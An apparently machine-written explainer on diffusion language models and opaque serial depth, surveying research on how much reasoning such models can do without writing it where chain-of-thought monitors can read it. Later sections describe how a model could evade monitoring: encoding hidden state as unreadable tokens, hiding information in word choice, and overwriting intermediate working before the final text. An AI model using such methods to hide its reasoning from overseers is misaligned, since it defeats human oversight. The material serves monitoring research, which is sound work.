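# How much unwritten reasoning a diffusion language model can do when only tokens pass between denoising steps

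## How diffusion language models write, and what serial depth measures

A large language model is a neural network that produces text in units called tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Most are autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right, one token per run of the network, and each new token joins the input to the next run. A diffusion language model works on a whole stretch of text at once. It starts from a block of placeholders or random tokens, called the canvas, and runs the same network over it many times, revising or filling in more of the text each time. One run of the network from its first layer to its last is a forward pass. A denoising step consists of a forward pass and the sampling rule that turns its output into the next canvas.

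Safety researchers care about the difference because of chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out in tokens before or alongside its answer. People and monitoring software can search a chain of thought for signs of deception or sabotage, but they can only find what the model has written. How much a model can work out without writing it down depends partly on what one run of the network passes to the next. Some diffusion models pass only tokens, while others also pass vectors of numbers.

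### The loop of a masked diffusion model

The usual example of a diffusion language model is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. For each training passage, they picked a masking rate at random, replaced roughly that share of the tokens with a mask token, and scored the network on how well it predicted the masked tokens. Like most language models, LLaDA is a transformer, but each position can draw on all the others, including later ones.

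The user sets the answer's length and the number of denoising steps, and the canvas starts fully masked. Suppose the canvas has eight positions and the user chooses four steps. In the first step, the network takes in the prompt and the eight masks and returns, for all positions in parallel, a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The sampler picks the most probable token at each position and uses its probability as a confidence score. It keeps the two tokens with the highest scores and masks the other six positions again. In the second step, the network takes in the prompt, the two kept tokens and the six masks, and predicts the six missing tokens afresh. The sampler keeps two more tokens at each step until no masks remain. In general, to reduce the masked share of the canvas from t to s, the sampler remasks a fraction s/t of the tokens it has just predicted. The theory behind the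 method calls for choosing those tokens at random, but remasking the least confident ones works much better in practice.

Only the committed tokens and the positions of the masks survive the step. The sampler discards everything else: the six rejected guesses, the confidence scores, the runner-up candidates at the two positions it kept, and all the activations, which are the intermediate numbers inside the network. Suppose the first pass gave "Paris" a probability of 0.4 and "Lyon" 0.35 at a position the sampler then left masked. The second pass receives only a mask there, with no record that either city was a candidate. The network also doesn't need the step number as an input, as Nie and colleagues explain, and LLaDA, unlike some later diffusion models, has no cache of activations like the one autoregressive models reuse from token to token. Each pass therefore starts again from the canvas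 and the prompt. A token-only model is a diffusion model in which nothing the network computes reaches the next step except tokens and masks.

### Samplers that can change a committed token

In LLaDA's loop a committed token is final, because the algorithm assigns it a confidence of 1 and remasks only the lowest-confidence tokens. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "failure to remask". For example, a sentence might open with "They sell" or "She sells". If the sampler fills both positions independently in the same step, it can commit "She sell", and no later step can correct the verb. The paper's sampler turns each committed token back into a mask with a chosen probability at each step, so the network can predict it again. This works on models that are already trained.

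Other samplers overwrite the token directly. *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses two confidence thresholds. The sampler fills a mask when the network's top candidate passes one threshold, and it replaces a committed token when a different token has become the top candidate and passes the other. It can also reopen completed blocks of text. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) keeps most of that design but resets a suspect token to a mask instead of swapping in a new one.

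DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model from 2026, uses no masks. Its canvas starts as tokens drawn uniformly at random, and any position can change at every step (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, 2026). At each step, the sampler accepts positions in order of rising entropy (a measure of how spread out the prediction is) until their total entropy reaches a fixed budget, then fills the remaining positions with new random tokens. *One Block Ahead* (2026) describes this rule in detail. The process repeats for at most 48 steps. DiffusionGemma also feeds its previous predictions back in as vectors (self-conditioning), so it is not a token-only model.

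Under LLaDA's rule, committed tokens never change, so someone who reads the final text misses only the order in which they arrived. Under a sampler that revises tokens, a token can appear on the canvas, influence several later passes and be removed before the end. Anyone who wants to see such tokens needs the trajectory, the full record of the canvas at every step.

A few revising samplers also keep numbers between steps. One variant by Wang and colleagues stores the probability each token had when it last entered the canvas. *MDPO* (2025) proposes ranking all positions by the highest confidence each has reached so far. The sampling rule uses these numbers but the network never receives them, so they can affect later passes only by changing which positions are masked.

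### Serial and parallel computation

The serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Following a trail of clues is serial work because each clue gives the location of the next, so a thousand people are no faster at it than one. Checking a thousand invoices for a missing signature is parallel work, since a thousand people can each check one at the same time.

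A transformer does a lot of parallel work in one forward pass but relatively little serial work. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) aims to measure the serial part. It uses circuit depth, a concept from complexity theory, because counting layers would require deciding whether a normalisation is a layer, and whether an attention layer, which combines information across all positions, should count for more than a simple linear layer. Circuit depth is a property of the function a network computes, regardless of how the network is implemented.

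A circuit here is a diagram of simple operations, called gates, joined by wires that each carry one number at a fixed precision. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow two kinds of gate. One applies an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum, to two numbers. The other applies a reasonably smooth function, or one made of reasonably smooth pieces, to a single number. An example is the activation function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output.

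Because a gate adds only two numbers, a long sum needs several rounds. To add eight numbers, four gates add them in pairs, two gates add the four results, and one gate adds the last two, which takes log₂ 8 = 3 rounds. Adding n terms this way takes a depth of log₂ n (rounded up), while adding them one after another takes n − 1. Making a sum wider therefore adds little depth. For Gemma 3 1B, a small autoregressive model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues arrive at a depth of 4,370 + 8 log₂ T for a text of T tokens, so doubling the text's length adds 8. At the model's maximum length, the total is 4,490.

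A network's serial depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, with a limit on the circuit's size. Without that limit, a shallow circuit could replace even a very long calculation by storing the answer for every possible input and looking it up. The size of such a table grows exponentially with the size of the input, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule it out by allowing only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. They acknowledge that other artificial shortcuts may remain, and suggest that it may be prudent in practical decisions to count only circuits that experts judge reasonable. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably intractable, but any allowed circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the depth. Published figures such as the 4,490 are upper bounds of this kind.

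Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output.

- In the first hidden layer each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU. The four neurons work in parallel, so the layer costs 1 + 1 = 2.
- Each neuron in the second hidden layer multiplies four values by weights (1), adds the four products (2) and applies ReLU (1), which costs 4.
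- The output multiplies four values by weights (1) and adds the products (2), which costs 3.

The total depth is 9. Doubling the width of both hidden layers would lengthen the two sums by one round each and raise the depth to 11. Doubling the number of hidden layers to four would raise it to 17.

### Opaque serial depth and what counts as readable

A model runs its network many times to write a long answer, and these runs form one large circuit in which the outputs of one run feed the inputs of the next. The circuit gets deeper with every token, but this isn't a concern if people can read the intermediate steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore mark some points in the circuit as readable, always including the prompt and the final output. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations from one readable point to another that passes through no other readable point.

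In an ordinary autoregressive model with a legible chain of thought, every token can be read, so the opaque serial depth is that of one forward pass. If the model instead feeds its last hidden vector back into its first layer, and nobody can read those vectors, a thousand such steps multiply the depth by a thousand. A text diffusion model with readable tokens on every canvas also has an opaque serial depth of one forward pass, which is the limit on unwritten computation in models that pass only tokens between denoising steps.

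Serial depth depends on which states are marked readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that no precise definition of readability exists. They suggest two ways to judge it. An evaluator can test whether a state's contents alone are enough to answer questions about the model's reasoning, for instance by setting up a situation with a known hidden fact and checking whether a monitor can recover it. The evaluator can also look at how training shaped the state. If training pushed it directly towards imitating human text or looking good to human judges, and other incentives were weak, its contents should mean roughly what a person would take them to mean. They also caution that a readable state shows one point in a computation and need not explain the steps between that point and the next. Chains of thought often do explain these steps because they imitate written human reasoning, but a text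 diffusion model with the same serial depth might not.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) turns the training-based approach into a checklist. Under its measure, NLS depth, a state counts as readable ("natural-language-rooted") when it meets four conditions.

- Pre-training, the initial phase in which a model learns to imitate existing data, must have shaped the state to produce material that people understand. Text qualifies, as do code, images and the output of other models.
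- The state's possible outputs must be tokens that got their meaning in pre-training, apart from a few symbols with a plain meaning of their own, such as an end-of-text marker. Invented tokens and hidden vectors fail.
- Developers must not have altered the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data. Sampling several tokens and feeding in the sum of their vectors fails, because nothing like that sum occurred in pre-training.
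- No gradients, the signals that adjust a network's weights in training, may flow back through the tokens from later computation. Sheffield and colleagues think the other conditions already imply this one, but they list it separately because breaking it is an especially likely way for tokens to become hard to monitor.

Reinforcement learning and other normal kinds of further training don't change whether a state counts as readable, even if they turn the chain of thought into gibberish. This rule is deliberate, because it lets a developer work out NLS depth before training begins. But "readable" then describes where the tokens came from, and a person may still be unable to follow them. Sheffield and colleagues count LLaDA as low-depth, though they suspect that diffusion models will reason much less legibly than autoregressive ones. They mention a stricter alternative that would cap how much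 text a single pass may produce. A sentence at a time seems fine to them, but 10,000 tokens does not.

### Why the two measures give different numbers

Google DeepMind and Redwood measure serial depth on different scales. A Redwood gate can be any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, and a circuit may have up to 10²⁶ gates. Multiplying two activations by fixed weights, adding the products and applying ReLU takes three gates in a row under DeepMind's rules but only one under Redwood's. The small network above takes one number and outputs one number, so at 32-bit precision a single Redwood gate can compute it, which reduces its depth from 9 to 1. Real networks have to combine thousands of inputs, two at a time, so the reduction is smaller, though still large. For Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues get an upper bound of 1,954, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues get upper bounds of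 4,490 by hand and 5,728 with their automatic calculator.

Ratios between depths computed by the same method are safer to use than the raw figures. Sheffield and colleagues advise companies with secret architectures to report their model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both computed the same way.

Both measures give equal weight to every operation they count. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, is unusually deep by Redwood's count because each of its 61 layers runs two long normalisation routines. Each routine adds about 100 operations to the depth, for a total of about 12,200. A routine takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so it has no room for reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call the result a flaw in their definition.

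## The case that unwritten computation is capped at one forward pass

The limit follows from the wiring of a token-only model. Suppose the model writes an answer in T denoising steps. Call the starting canvas x₀ and the canvases after each step x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_T, which is the finished text. Write p for the prompt, f for the network and g for the sampling rule, which also takes in the old canvas so that it can copy across the committed tokens. Step t is then:

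xₜ = g( f(p, xₜ₋₁), xₜ₋₁ )

The whole generation forms one graph, with a node for each operation and an arrow from each operation to every other that uses its result. The graph contains T copies of the network, each followed by the sampling rule.

1. An operation in step t + 1 can draw on other operations in the same step, the prompt, the network's weights, fresh random numbers for sampling, and the canvas xₜ. It has no other inputs.
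2. Nothing that happens in step t changes the prompt, the weights or the random numbers. Every path from inside step t to inside step t + 1 therefore crosses xₜ, and a path that runs on to step t + 5 crosses five canvases on the way.
3. Mark the prompt and every canvas as readable. A path with no readable point between its two ends must then stay inside a single step. It starts at a token of the prompt or of xₜ₋₁ and ends at a token of xₜ.
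4. The longest such path is as long as the network is deep, plus the depth of the sampling rule. T has dropped out, so a generation of 1,000 steps has the same opaque serial depth as one of ten.

The sampling rule adds little serial depth. Under LLaDA's rule, the sampler finds the most probable of 126,464 tokens at each position, which takes 17 rounds of pairwise comparison. It then ranks the C positions by confidence. To do this, it can compare all pairs of positions in parallel, which adds one gate of depth, and then count how many positions have higher confidence than each one. Each count is a sum of C terms, so it takes log₂ C rounds, or 10 for a canvas of 1,024 positions. One more gate checks whether the count is low enough for the token to stay. Including the final projection onto the vocabulary, the total depth is roughly 50 gates by Redwood's rules, compared with thousands for the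 network.

Engels and colleagues found a similarly small overhead when they ran Google DeepMind's calculator on DiffusionGemma. If the states between its denoising steps count as readable, the upper bound on its opaque serial depth is 23,571. That is 11% higher than the bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the autoregressive model from which Google DeepMind adapted DiffusionGemma. The extra depth grows only in proportion to the number of layers times log C.

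Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this reasoning to give text diffusion models the depth of a single forward pass. Sheffield and colleagues use it to class LLaDA as low-depth, and they put Dream, another token-only model, in the same class. They also expect that a token-only model at the scale of today's leading systems would not have high opaque depth compared with its rivals.

### An estimate for LLaDA

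Sheffield and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the depth of a standard transformer with L layers, a width of d numbers per position and a text of S tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17), with each logarithm rounded up

Nearly all of this depth comes from long sums. Nie and colleagues list LLaDA 8B as having 32 layers, a width of 4,096, 32 attention heads (so 128 numbers per head) and a feed-forward layer 12,288 numbers wide. In each layer, three sums run over the 4,096 numbers at a position (12 rounds each), one over the 128 numbers in a head (7), one over the 12,288 numbers in the feed-forward layer (14), and one over the positions in the text (10, for 1,024 tokens). With 8 gates for everything else, a layer has a depth of 36 + 7 + 14 + 10 + 8 = 75. The short formula also gives 75. It assumes a feed-forward layer four times the width, while LLaDA's is three times, but the sum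 takes 14 rounds in both cases after rounding up.

The formula gives an estimate of 2,400 for LLaDA, from 32 layers at 75 each, but this is not a gate-by-gate count. Sheffield and colleagues did count Gemma 3 1B gate by gate and got 1,954. The fuller version of the formula gives roughly 1,900 for that model, so an error of a few per cent seems likely. Text length has little effect on the LLaDA estimate, which rises to 2,464 at 4,096 tokens, the longest text used in LLaDA's pre-training. Google DeepMind's finer gates would give a larger number. Adapting their hand count for a Gemma layer to a plainer layer, with one normalisation before each half, gives about 128 a layer and 4,100 in all.

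Suppose LLaDA writes 1,024 tokens in 128 steps, committing eight per step. If only tokens pass between steps, its opaque serial depth stays at about 2,400. If unreadable vectors also passed between steps, the depth would be 128 × 2,400, or about 307,000. The ratio of 128 is the same under either group's counting rules.

In practice LLaDA often takes more steps than that. For generation benchmarks, Nie and colleagues gave the base model 1,024 steps for 1,024 tokens, and found that accuracy on maths and coding problems rose as the number of steps approached the length of the answer. The model may need the extra serial depth, but the gain could equally come from reducing the "She sell" problem, since a sampler that commits fewer tokens at once makes fewer clashing choices.

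### What the cap covers and what it leaves open

The cap limits each unbroken stretch of unwritten computation, but not the total. Over 128 steps, a token-only model can still do about 307,000 operations in a row, provided that all the information carried from one pass to the next is on the canvas. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want AI systems to work this way, with high serial depth and low opaque serial depth.

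The cap also doesn't limit parallel work. LLaDA has about 7 billion weights outside its embedding tables, and a forward pass uses each of them once per position. Over 1,024 positions that is about 7 trillion multiplications, or about 3 billion for each of the 2,400 rounds. A pass can therefore retrieve many facts, or compare many options at once, without writing any of them down. For example, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Nie and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned LLaDA three positions to fill, one for the letter of the answer and two for end markers. The end markers carry no information about the question, so the letter had to come from a single pass over it. The model got 65.5% right.

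The cap still allows a model to repeat unwritten reasoning. Every pass takes in the whole prompt, so any conclusion the network can reach in one pass, it can reach again in later passes. An unwritten conclusion can therefore influence every token of a long answer. But if reaching the conclusion takes a full pass, a later pass can't build on it, because that pass would have to use all its own depth working it out again.

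### A calculation in twelve stages

Suppose a calculation has 12 stages, each needing the result of the one before, with no shortcut. A standard candidate is to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a huge number whose factors nobody knows, square that remainder, and so on. Cryptographers have built puzzles on the belief that extra processors don't speed this up. Suppose also that the network can complete three stages in one pass (three is an arbitrary choice). Let r₃ be the result of stage 3, r₆ the result of stage 6, and so on.

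| Pass | Takes from the canvas | Works out | Must leave on the canvas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | stages 1 to 3 | r₃ |
| 2 | r₃ | stages 4 to 6 | r₆ |
| 3 | r₆ | stages 7 to 9 | r₉ |
| 4 | r₉ | stages 10 to 12 | the answer |

The model needs at least four passes, and it must write at least three intermediate results on the canvas before the answer. In general, if a model can complete s stages per pass, a computation with n stages needs n/s passes, rounded up, and one fewer written intermediate result than passes.

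The model could need more passes if the first one computes r₃ with low confidence, because LLaDA's sampler then masks the position again and the second pass has to start over. The canvas also needs room for intermediate results. The three-position MMLU setup has none, and LLaDA never changes a committed token, so the model can't store r₃ temporarily in the answer's position. A sampler that revises tokens could put r₃ there and overwrite it later, leaving it visible only in the trajectory.

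Better training could reduce the number of passes needed. Sheffield and colleagues mention work that trains models to do several written steps of reasoning in one pass. This doesn't deepen the network, but it could help a model use more of the depth it has. If a model completed four stages per pass, the same calculation would need three passes and two written results.

### Chains that a parallel method can shorten

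Many calculations that look serial have a shortcut. Suppose a prompt lists 1,000 numbered rooms and, for each one, the number of the room to go to next. A person would find where 12 moves from room 1 lead by following the list one move at a time, but a network can work on every room at once. In one round it can work out where two moves lead from each room. A second round combines that list with itself to give the result of four moves, and a third gives eight.

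A network that can do three such rounds in a pass would get eight moves ahead in the first pass and write down that room number. In the second pass it would rebuild the two-move and four-move lists from the prompt, then jump four moves on from the number on the canvas. The 12 moves would take two passes and one written result, compared with four passes and three written results without the shortcut. The shortcut requires much more parallel work, but a forward pass has plenty of capacity for that.

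So the number of intermediate results a model must write down for a task depends on the task's serial depth, which can't be inferred from how a person would solve it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely here on complexity theory. Under widely believed but unproven conjectures, some problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time have no shallow circuit, meaning one whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. One of them is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing a sequence of actions when their outcomes are uncertain. This supports the idea that long-range planning needs serial work, but it only describes how the required depth grows with problem size. It doesn't give the size of planning problem at which a network 2,400 gates deep would fail.

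*On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies the same kind of theory to diffusion models. It shows that masked diffusion models whose number of denoising steps grows very slowly with the length of the problem (as a power of its logarithm) can solve exactly the problems in the class NC, which many processors working together can solve very quickly. Masked diffusion models can also imitate an autoregressive model with a chain of thought, though somewhat inefficiently. The paper concludes that diffusion suits highly parallel problems, while autoregressive chains of thought suit inherently sequential ones. If that holds for trained models, a diffusion model needs many steps to solve a serial problem, and each step adds a canvas to the record.

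### How many bits a canvas can carry

The derivation limits the length of a path but not how much information crosses the canvas. Gemma 3's vocabulary has 262,144 tokens, which is 2¹⁸, so one token can carry at most 18 bits. An autoregressive model with that vocabulary adds at most 18 bits to its text per forward pass. A canvas of 256 positions, the size that DiffusionGemma uses, can carry up to 256 × 18 = 4,608 bits, or 576 bytes, from one step to the next. By comparison, a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits at a single position.

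In a masked model, the choice of which positions to commit also carries information. With LLaDA's vocabulary, a token can carry up to about 17 bits, so two tokens committed in the first step can carry up to about 34. On a 256-position canvas, the choice among 32,640 possible pairs of positions can add up to about 15 bits. When half the canvas is full, the pattern of masks can carry up to about 252 bits, in addition to about 2,170 in the tokens.

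Over a full generation of 128 steps at two tokens each, the order in which tokens are committed could carry up to about 1,560 bits, compared with about 4,340 for the final text. A person who reads only the final text sees none of those 1,560 bits. The network doesn't receive most of them either, because each pass gets the current pattern of masks but not the order in which the positions were filled. Both figures are upper limits, and real generations should fall far below them, because most tokens in a sentence are fairly predictable and a confidence rule picks the positions.

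A wide canvas lets many results pass between denoising steps in parallel, but it doesn't lengthen any path. In the 12-stage example, each step passes one number to the next. A 256-position canvas has room for dozens of unrelated chains, each advancing three stages per forward pass, with their intermediate results mixed together in one block of text. Sheffield and colleagues discuss an alternative definition that counts a point in the computation as readable only if few bits pass through it, whatever those bits mean. Under that definition, language diffusion models would have high opaque serial depth. Models that reason in short sequences of invented tokens would have low depth, which Sheffield and colleagues think might be unfortunate because such tokens could be hard to monitor. Their main definition ignores the number of bits, and the cap for LLaDA depends on that choice.

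### The assumptions behind the cap

The derivation holds for a given model only if all of the following are true.

- Only tokens and masks reach the network from earlier steps. Self-conditioning vectors break this assumption outright, and cached activations may do so.
- Any numbers that the sampler keeps for itself stay out of the network and feed only simple rules. The sampler proposed in *MDPO*, which ranks positions by their highest confidence so far, passes this test. The highest of 128 numbers takes seven rounds to find, so over 128 steps its memory adds about seven gates to the longest path.
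- The model has no other store that it can write to and later use. Some architectures update their own weights while they generate an answer, and Sheffield and colleagues count those updates as unreadable state passing between runs. A memory bank of activations that lasts from one query to the next is worse. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that with such a memory, the size of the network and the length of the text no longer put any bound on the depth.
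- One forward pass has a fixed and known depth. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a design that repeats a block of layers inside a single denoising step, which adds depth without adding parameters. If a model of LLaDA's size ran all its layers four times per step, its opaque serial depth would go from 2,400 to 9,600. The cap would still be one forward pass, but a much longer one.
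- The network uses numbers of ordinary precision. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that an architecture with far more bits per number would need a separate analysis.
- The tokens on every canvas count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this by pointing to how developers usually train these models. Training applies one denoising step to a corrupted text and scores the result against the original, so the output of each step learns to imitate human writing and has no other job. If training ran several steps before scoring the result, the canvases in between would also learn to be useful to later steps, and their meaning could drift. LLaDA fits the favourable case, since Nie and colleagues trained it one step at a time and used no reinforcement learning. Of all the assumptions, this one is the most open to dispute.

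## The objection that written tokens can still hide the reasoning

A critic can accept the derivation and still object that the cap doesn't ensure that a person reading the canvases can follow the reasoning. The cap also doesn't limit how much the model computes across many canvases. A model could stay within the cap while writing its reasoning in a form nobody understands, or overwriting it before denoising ends, and a monitor would then learn very little.

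### How much a model can compute through its canvas

In *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Anej Svete and Ashish Sabharwal work out what an idealised token-only model could compute with well-chosen weights. At each step, one transformer, the planner, picks the positions to fill, and another, the predictor, picks the tokens. The planner may pick positions that already hold tokens, so the model can replace earlier tokens. The separate planner is only a convenience, because a single transformer can do both jobs if the sampler fills the positions where that transformer is most confident.

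Svete and Sabharwal study how many denoising steps and canvas positions a model with a fixed number of layers needs as prompts get longer. If the number of steps is also fixed, the model can in principle solve only what a transformer with enough blank positions could solve in one pass. In their setting, such a model cannot decide whether a long string of bits contains an even number of ones. If the number of steps can grow as a power of the prompt's length, the model can solve anything an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for a manageable problem. The computation a model can do by writing tokens is therefore limited only by its steps and space.

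Svete and Sabharwal's central result compares masked diffusion with padded looped transformers. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers repeatedly, passing its hidden vectors from the end of the block straight back to the start. Padding adds blank positions after the prompt, which give the model more vectors to work with. Such a model writes nothing until it has finished, so its opaque serial depth grows with every loop. Svete and Sabharwal prove that masked diffusion models can solve the same problems in the same number of steps if the canvas is large enough.

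The table gives the resources needed for each imitation they construct. T is the number of steps or loops, P the number of output or padding positions, N the length of the prompt, D the width of the vectors and L the number of layers. None of the imitations takes extra steps.

| Imitator | What it imitates | Positions it needs | Why it needs more than P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded looped transformer | Masked diffusion | P | It doesn't |
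| Masked diffusion | Padded looped transformer | (N + P) × D | It writes the vectors out as tokens |
| Masked diffusion | Chain of thought with several tokens per step | P + (N + P)² | Its attention runs both ways and must imitate left-to-right attention |
| Chain of thought with several tokens per step | Masked diffusion | L × T × (N + P) | It can't revise, so it writes the whole canvas again at every step, and it must imitate two-way attention |
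| Masked diffusion that never replaces tokens | Masked diffusion that does | T × P | It writes each new canvas into fresh positions |

The second row matters most for the objection. At the end of each loop, the looped transformer holds a vector of D numbers at every position. In the construction each number is a single bit, and the diffusion model writes each bit as a token in a reserved place on the canvas. The next pass collects the D tokens for each position, rebuilds the vector, and runs the block of layers again. This model stays within the cap because only tokens pass between its steps, yet it does the same calculation as a model that loops its vectors without writing them down. Its canvas would consist of readable zeros and ones that nobody can interpret.

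Such a canvas would fail Brown-Cohen and colleagues' readability test with a known hidden fact. It could still pass Sheffield and colleagues' readability checklist if reinforcement learning had produced the code without any change to the model's design.

The full construction copies every vector onto the canvas, which takes far more space than real models have. LLaDA's vectors are 4,096 numbers wide, so with a 100-token prompt and 1,024 output positions, the construction would need about 4.6 million canvas positions, even at one bit per number. The requirement looks smaller in the theory because the theory assumes a width that grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. But hiding something useful could take much less space, since a few dozen tokens could hold one intermediate result.

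A better reply is that Svete and Sabharwal prove only that suitable weights exist. They leave open whether training would find them, and they expect transformers to have difficulty learning the planning their constructions use. The constructions also rely on position labels that supply the results of divisions the network couldn't compute itself. LLaDA's training also works against a private code, since it rewards each step for restoring human text. But a model could, in principle, encode information in its choice among equally natural wordings, and a reader who understood every sentence would miss it.

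### Where diffusion beats a chain of thought

Svete and Sabharwal also find a bottleneck, but in the chain of thought. Suppose a prompt lists 1,024 shuffles of five cards and asks for the final order. Assume one token can name any of the 120 possible shuffles, and one forward pass can only merge neighbouring pairs. A diffusion model merges the list into 512 shuffles in its first pass, 256 in its second, and so on, finishing after ten. A chain of thought writes one token per pass, so it has added only ten tokens by then.

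In general, masked diffusion with N canvas positions can solve this kind of problem in about log N steps, including every problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve in one read of the input. If a widely believed conjecture about shallow circuits holds, a chain of thought of about log N tokens can't solve all of these problems. This comparison is about scaling as N grows, and a large network would probably handle 1,024 shuffles in a single pass.

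The advantage disappears on problems with no parallel shortcut, such as finding the output of a large circuit of logic gates, where each gate may depend on the one before. A diffusion model probably needs many steps to solve these problems, which helps monitoring because each step leaves a canvas to read.

The final canvas may not show all the working that was written. In the card example, the working comes to 1,023 shuffles. If the sampler never replaces tokens, all of them stay in the final text. If it can replace tokens, it can write the 256 results of the second pass over some of the 512 from the first, and continue until only the answer is left. One more pass could then replace any leftover working with ordinary prose.

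### A proof that diffusion adds only constant depth

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, seem to contradict all this. They argue that many important problems need long chains of dependent steps, and they prove that a diffusion model can't carry out such chains if each pass of its network has constant depth. Even with infinitely many denoising steps, the model can solve only problems that some constant-depth network could also solve.

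Their proof starts from an existing bound on how far a diffusion model's outputs lie, after T steps, from the distribution it should produce:

error ≤ c × [ (d / T) × (log T)³ + ε × √(log T) ]

Here c is a constant, d is roughly the number of independent directions in which correct answers can vary, and ε is the gap between the trained network and an ideal one. As T grows, the first part shrinks and the second grows very slowly. If d stays the same for larger problems and ε is small, some fixed number of steps, perhaps 50, brings the error below one half for problems of every size, and 50 passes through a constant-depth network are still a constant-depth computation.

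To remove the randomness, Liu and colleagues run many copies in parallel with different random seeds and take a majority vote. They show that some set of seeds gives the right answer on every input of a given length, although finding that set may take exponential time. The problem therefore already had a constant-depth solution, and the thousands of further steps only refine an answer that was already likely to be right.

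Svete and Sabharwal prove a version of this for tokens. Suppose that the sampler fills positions in random order and that the network's predictions are exactly right for every partly filled canvas. The sampler will sometimes fill the answer's position first, while the rest of the canvas is blank. For its prediction to be exact in that case, the network must be able to compute the answer from the prompt alone in one pass, so the other steps aren't necessary for finding the answer.

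So the two papers differ in their assumptions, and the proofs don't conflict.

| | Liu and colleagues | Svete and Sabharwal | LLaDA writing out its working |
|---|---|---|---|
| What passes between steps | Continuous values with Gaussian noise | Tokens and masks | Tokens and masks |
| Size of the output as problems grow | Fixed | Can grow | Can grow, up to the length the user sets |
| What the network computes | A close match to the ideal denoiser | Anything that suitable weights allow | An imperfect match to the ideal denoiser |
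| Which positions come first | No choice, since noise covers the whole output | The planner decides | The most confident positions |

The kind of noise probably matters least, since a similar argument gives much the same result for tokens. The size of the output matters more, because Liu and colleagues state that their theorem may not hold if the output grows with the problem, as it does when the text includes intermediate steps. The theorem fits much better when a model fills in a single letter on a multiple-choice test, where there is no room for intermediate steps anyway.

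The assumption of accurate predictions fails on serial problems, where it matters, because no network of fixed depth can make exact predictions for them from a blank canvas. Liu and colleagues accept that a network whose predictions are far enough from exact could carry out any computation through the same sampler. A model like LLaDA can also fill the easy positions first and leave the hard ones until the canvas holds the intermediate results they depend on.

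Experimental evidence on whether extra steps help is limited. Liu and colleagues point out that image diffusion models stop improving at about 300 steps, and that an early text diffusion model predicted text about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024. But the text result was measured by perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts ordinary writing, and most ordinary writing needs no long chain of calculation. Nie and colleagues found that LLaDA's accuracy on maths and code rose with more steps, though that could be because tokens chosen together clashed less often.

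If Liu and colleagues' theorem describes a model well, its canvases carry little intermediate reasoning and the model can't solve hard serial problems, which limits the harm it could plan. If Svete and Sabharwal's analysis describes it better, the canvases may carry a lot of intermediate reasoning, and the main question is whether people can follow it. Training that rewarded only correct final answers over many denoising steps could move a model from the first case to the second.

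### Working that disappears before the final text

DiffusionGemma can change any token at any step, so a reader of the final text can miss some of its reasoning. In one case study by Engels and colleagues, the canvas at one stage held the digit 3, which the model used to compute a sequence and later replaced with the word "Gold".

DiffusionGemma also passes vectors between its steps, so the 3 might have influenced later passes through the vectors as well as the tokens. This one case therefore can't show that a token-only model would do the same. But this sequence of events could happen without vectors, in any sampler that replaces tokens.

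The trajectory solves this problem, because it includes the canvas on which the 3 appeared. In a token-only model, a complete trajectory contains every result that carries over from one pass to a later one. It also takes little space to store, since 48 canvases of 256 tokens come to 12,288 tokens, or about 28 kilobytes at 18 bits per token. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which cuts the total to between 3,072 and 4,096 tokens. Reading the trajectory is harder. A monitor would have to go through 12 to 48 times as much text as the final canvas, and on DiffusionGemma's early canvases most of that text is random filler from the sampler. A useful record would mark which tokens the sampler had accepted, so that a program could pick out the accepted tokens that later changed.

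A record of the 3 doesn't prove that the sequence depended on it. In a token-only model, the prompt, the canvas and the random seed determine every later step, so an investigator can test this directly by changing the 3 to a 5 in the saved canvas and rerunning the remaining steps. If the sequence changes, it depended on the digit. The same experiment on DiffusionGemma would also require restoring or editing the vectors.

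A sampler that never replaces tokens avoids the problem. Under LLaDA's rule, a 3 that the model used in a later pass would still be in the final text. Such a model can compute whatever a revising model can, but it may need T times as much canvas because it can't reuse space (last row of the first table). For 48 steps and a 256-token canvas, that is 12,288 positions, the same size as the revising model's full trajectory, because the model in effect writes its trajectory into the answer. The practical drawback is that the model can't fix its mistakes.

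### Answers that come before or after their explanations

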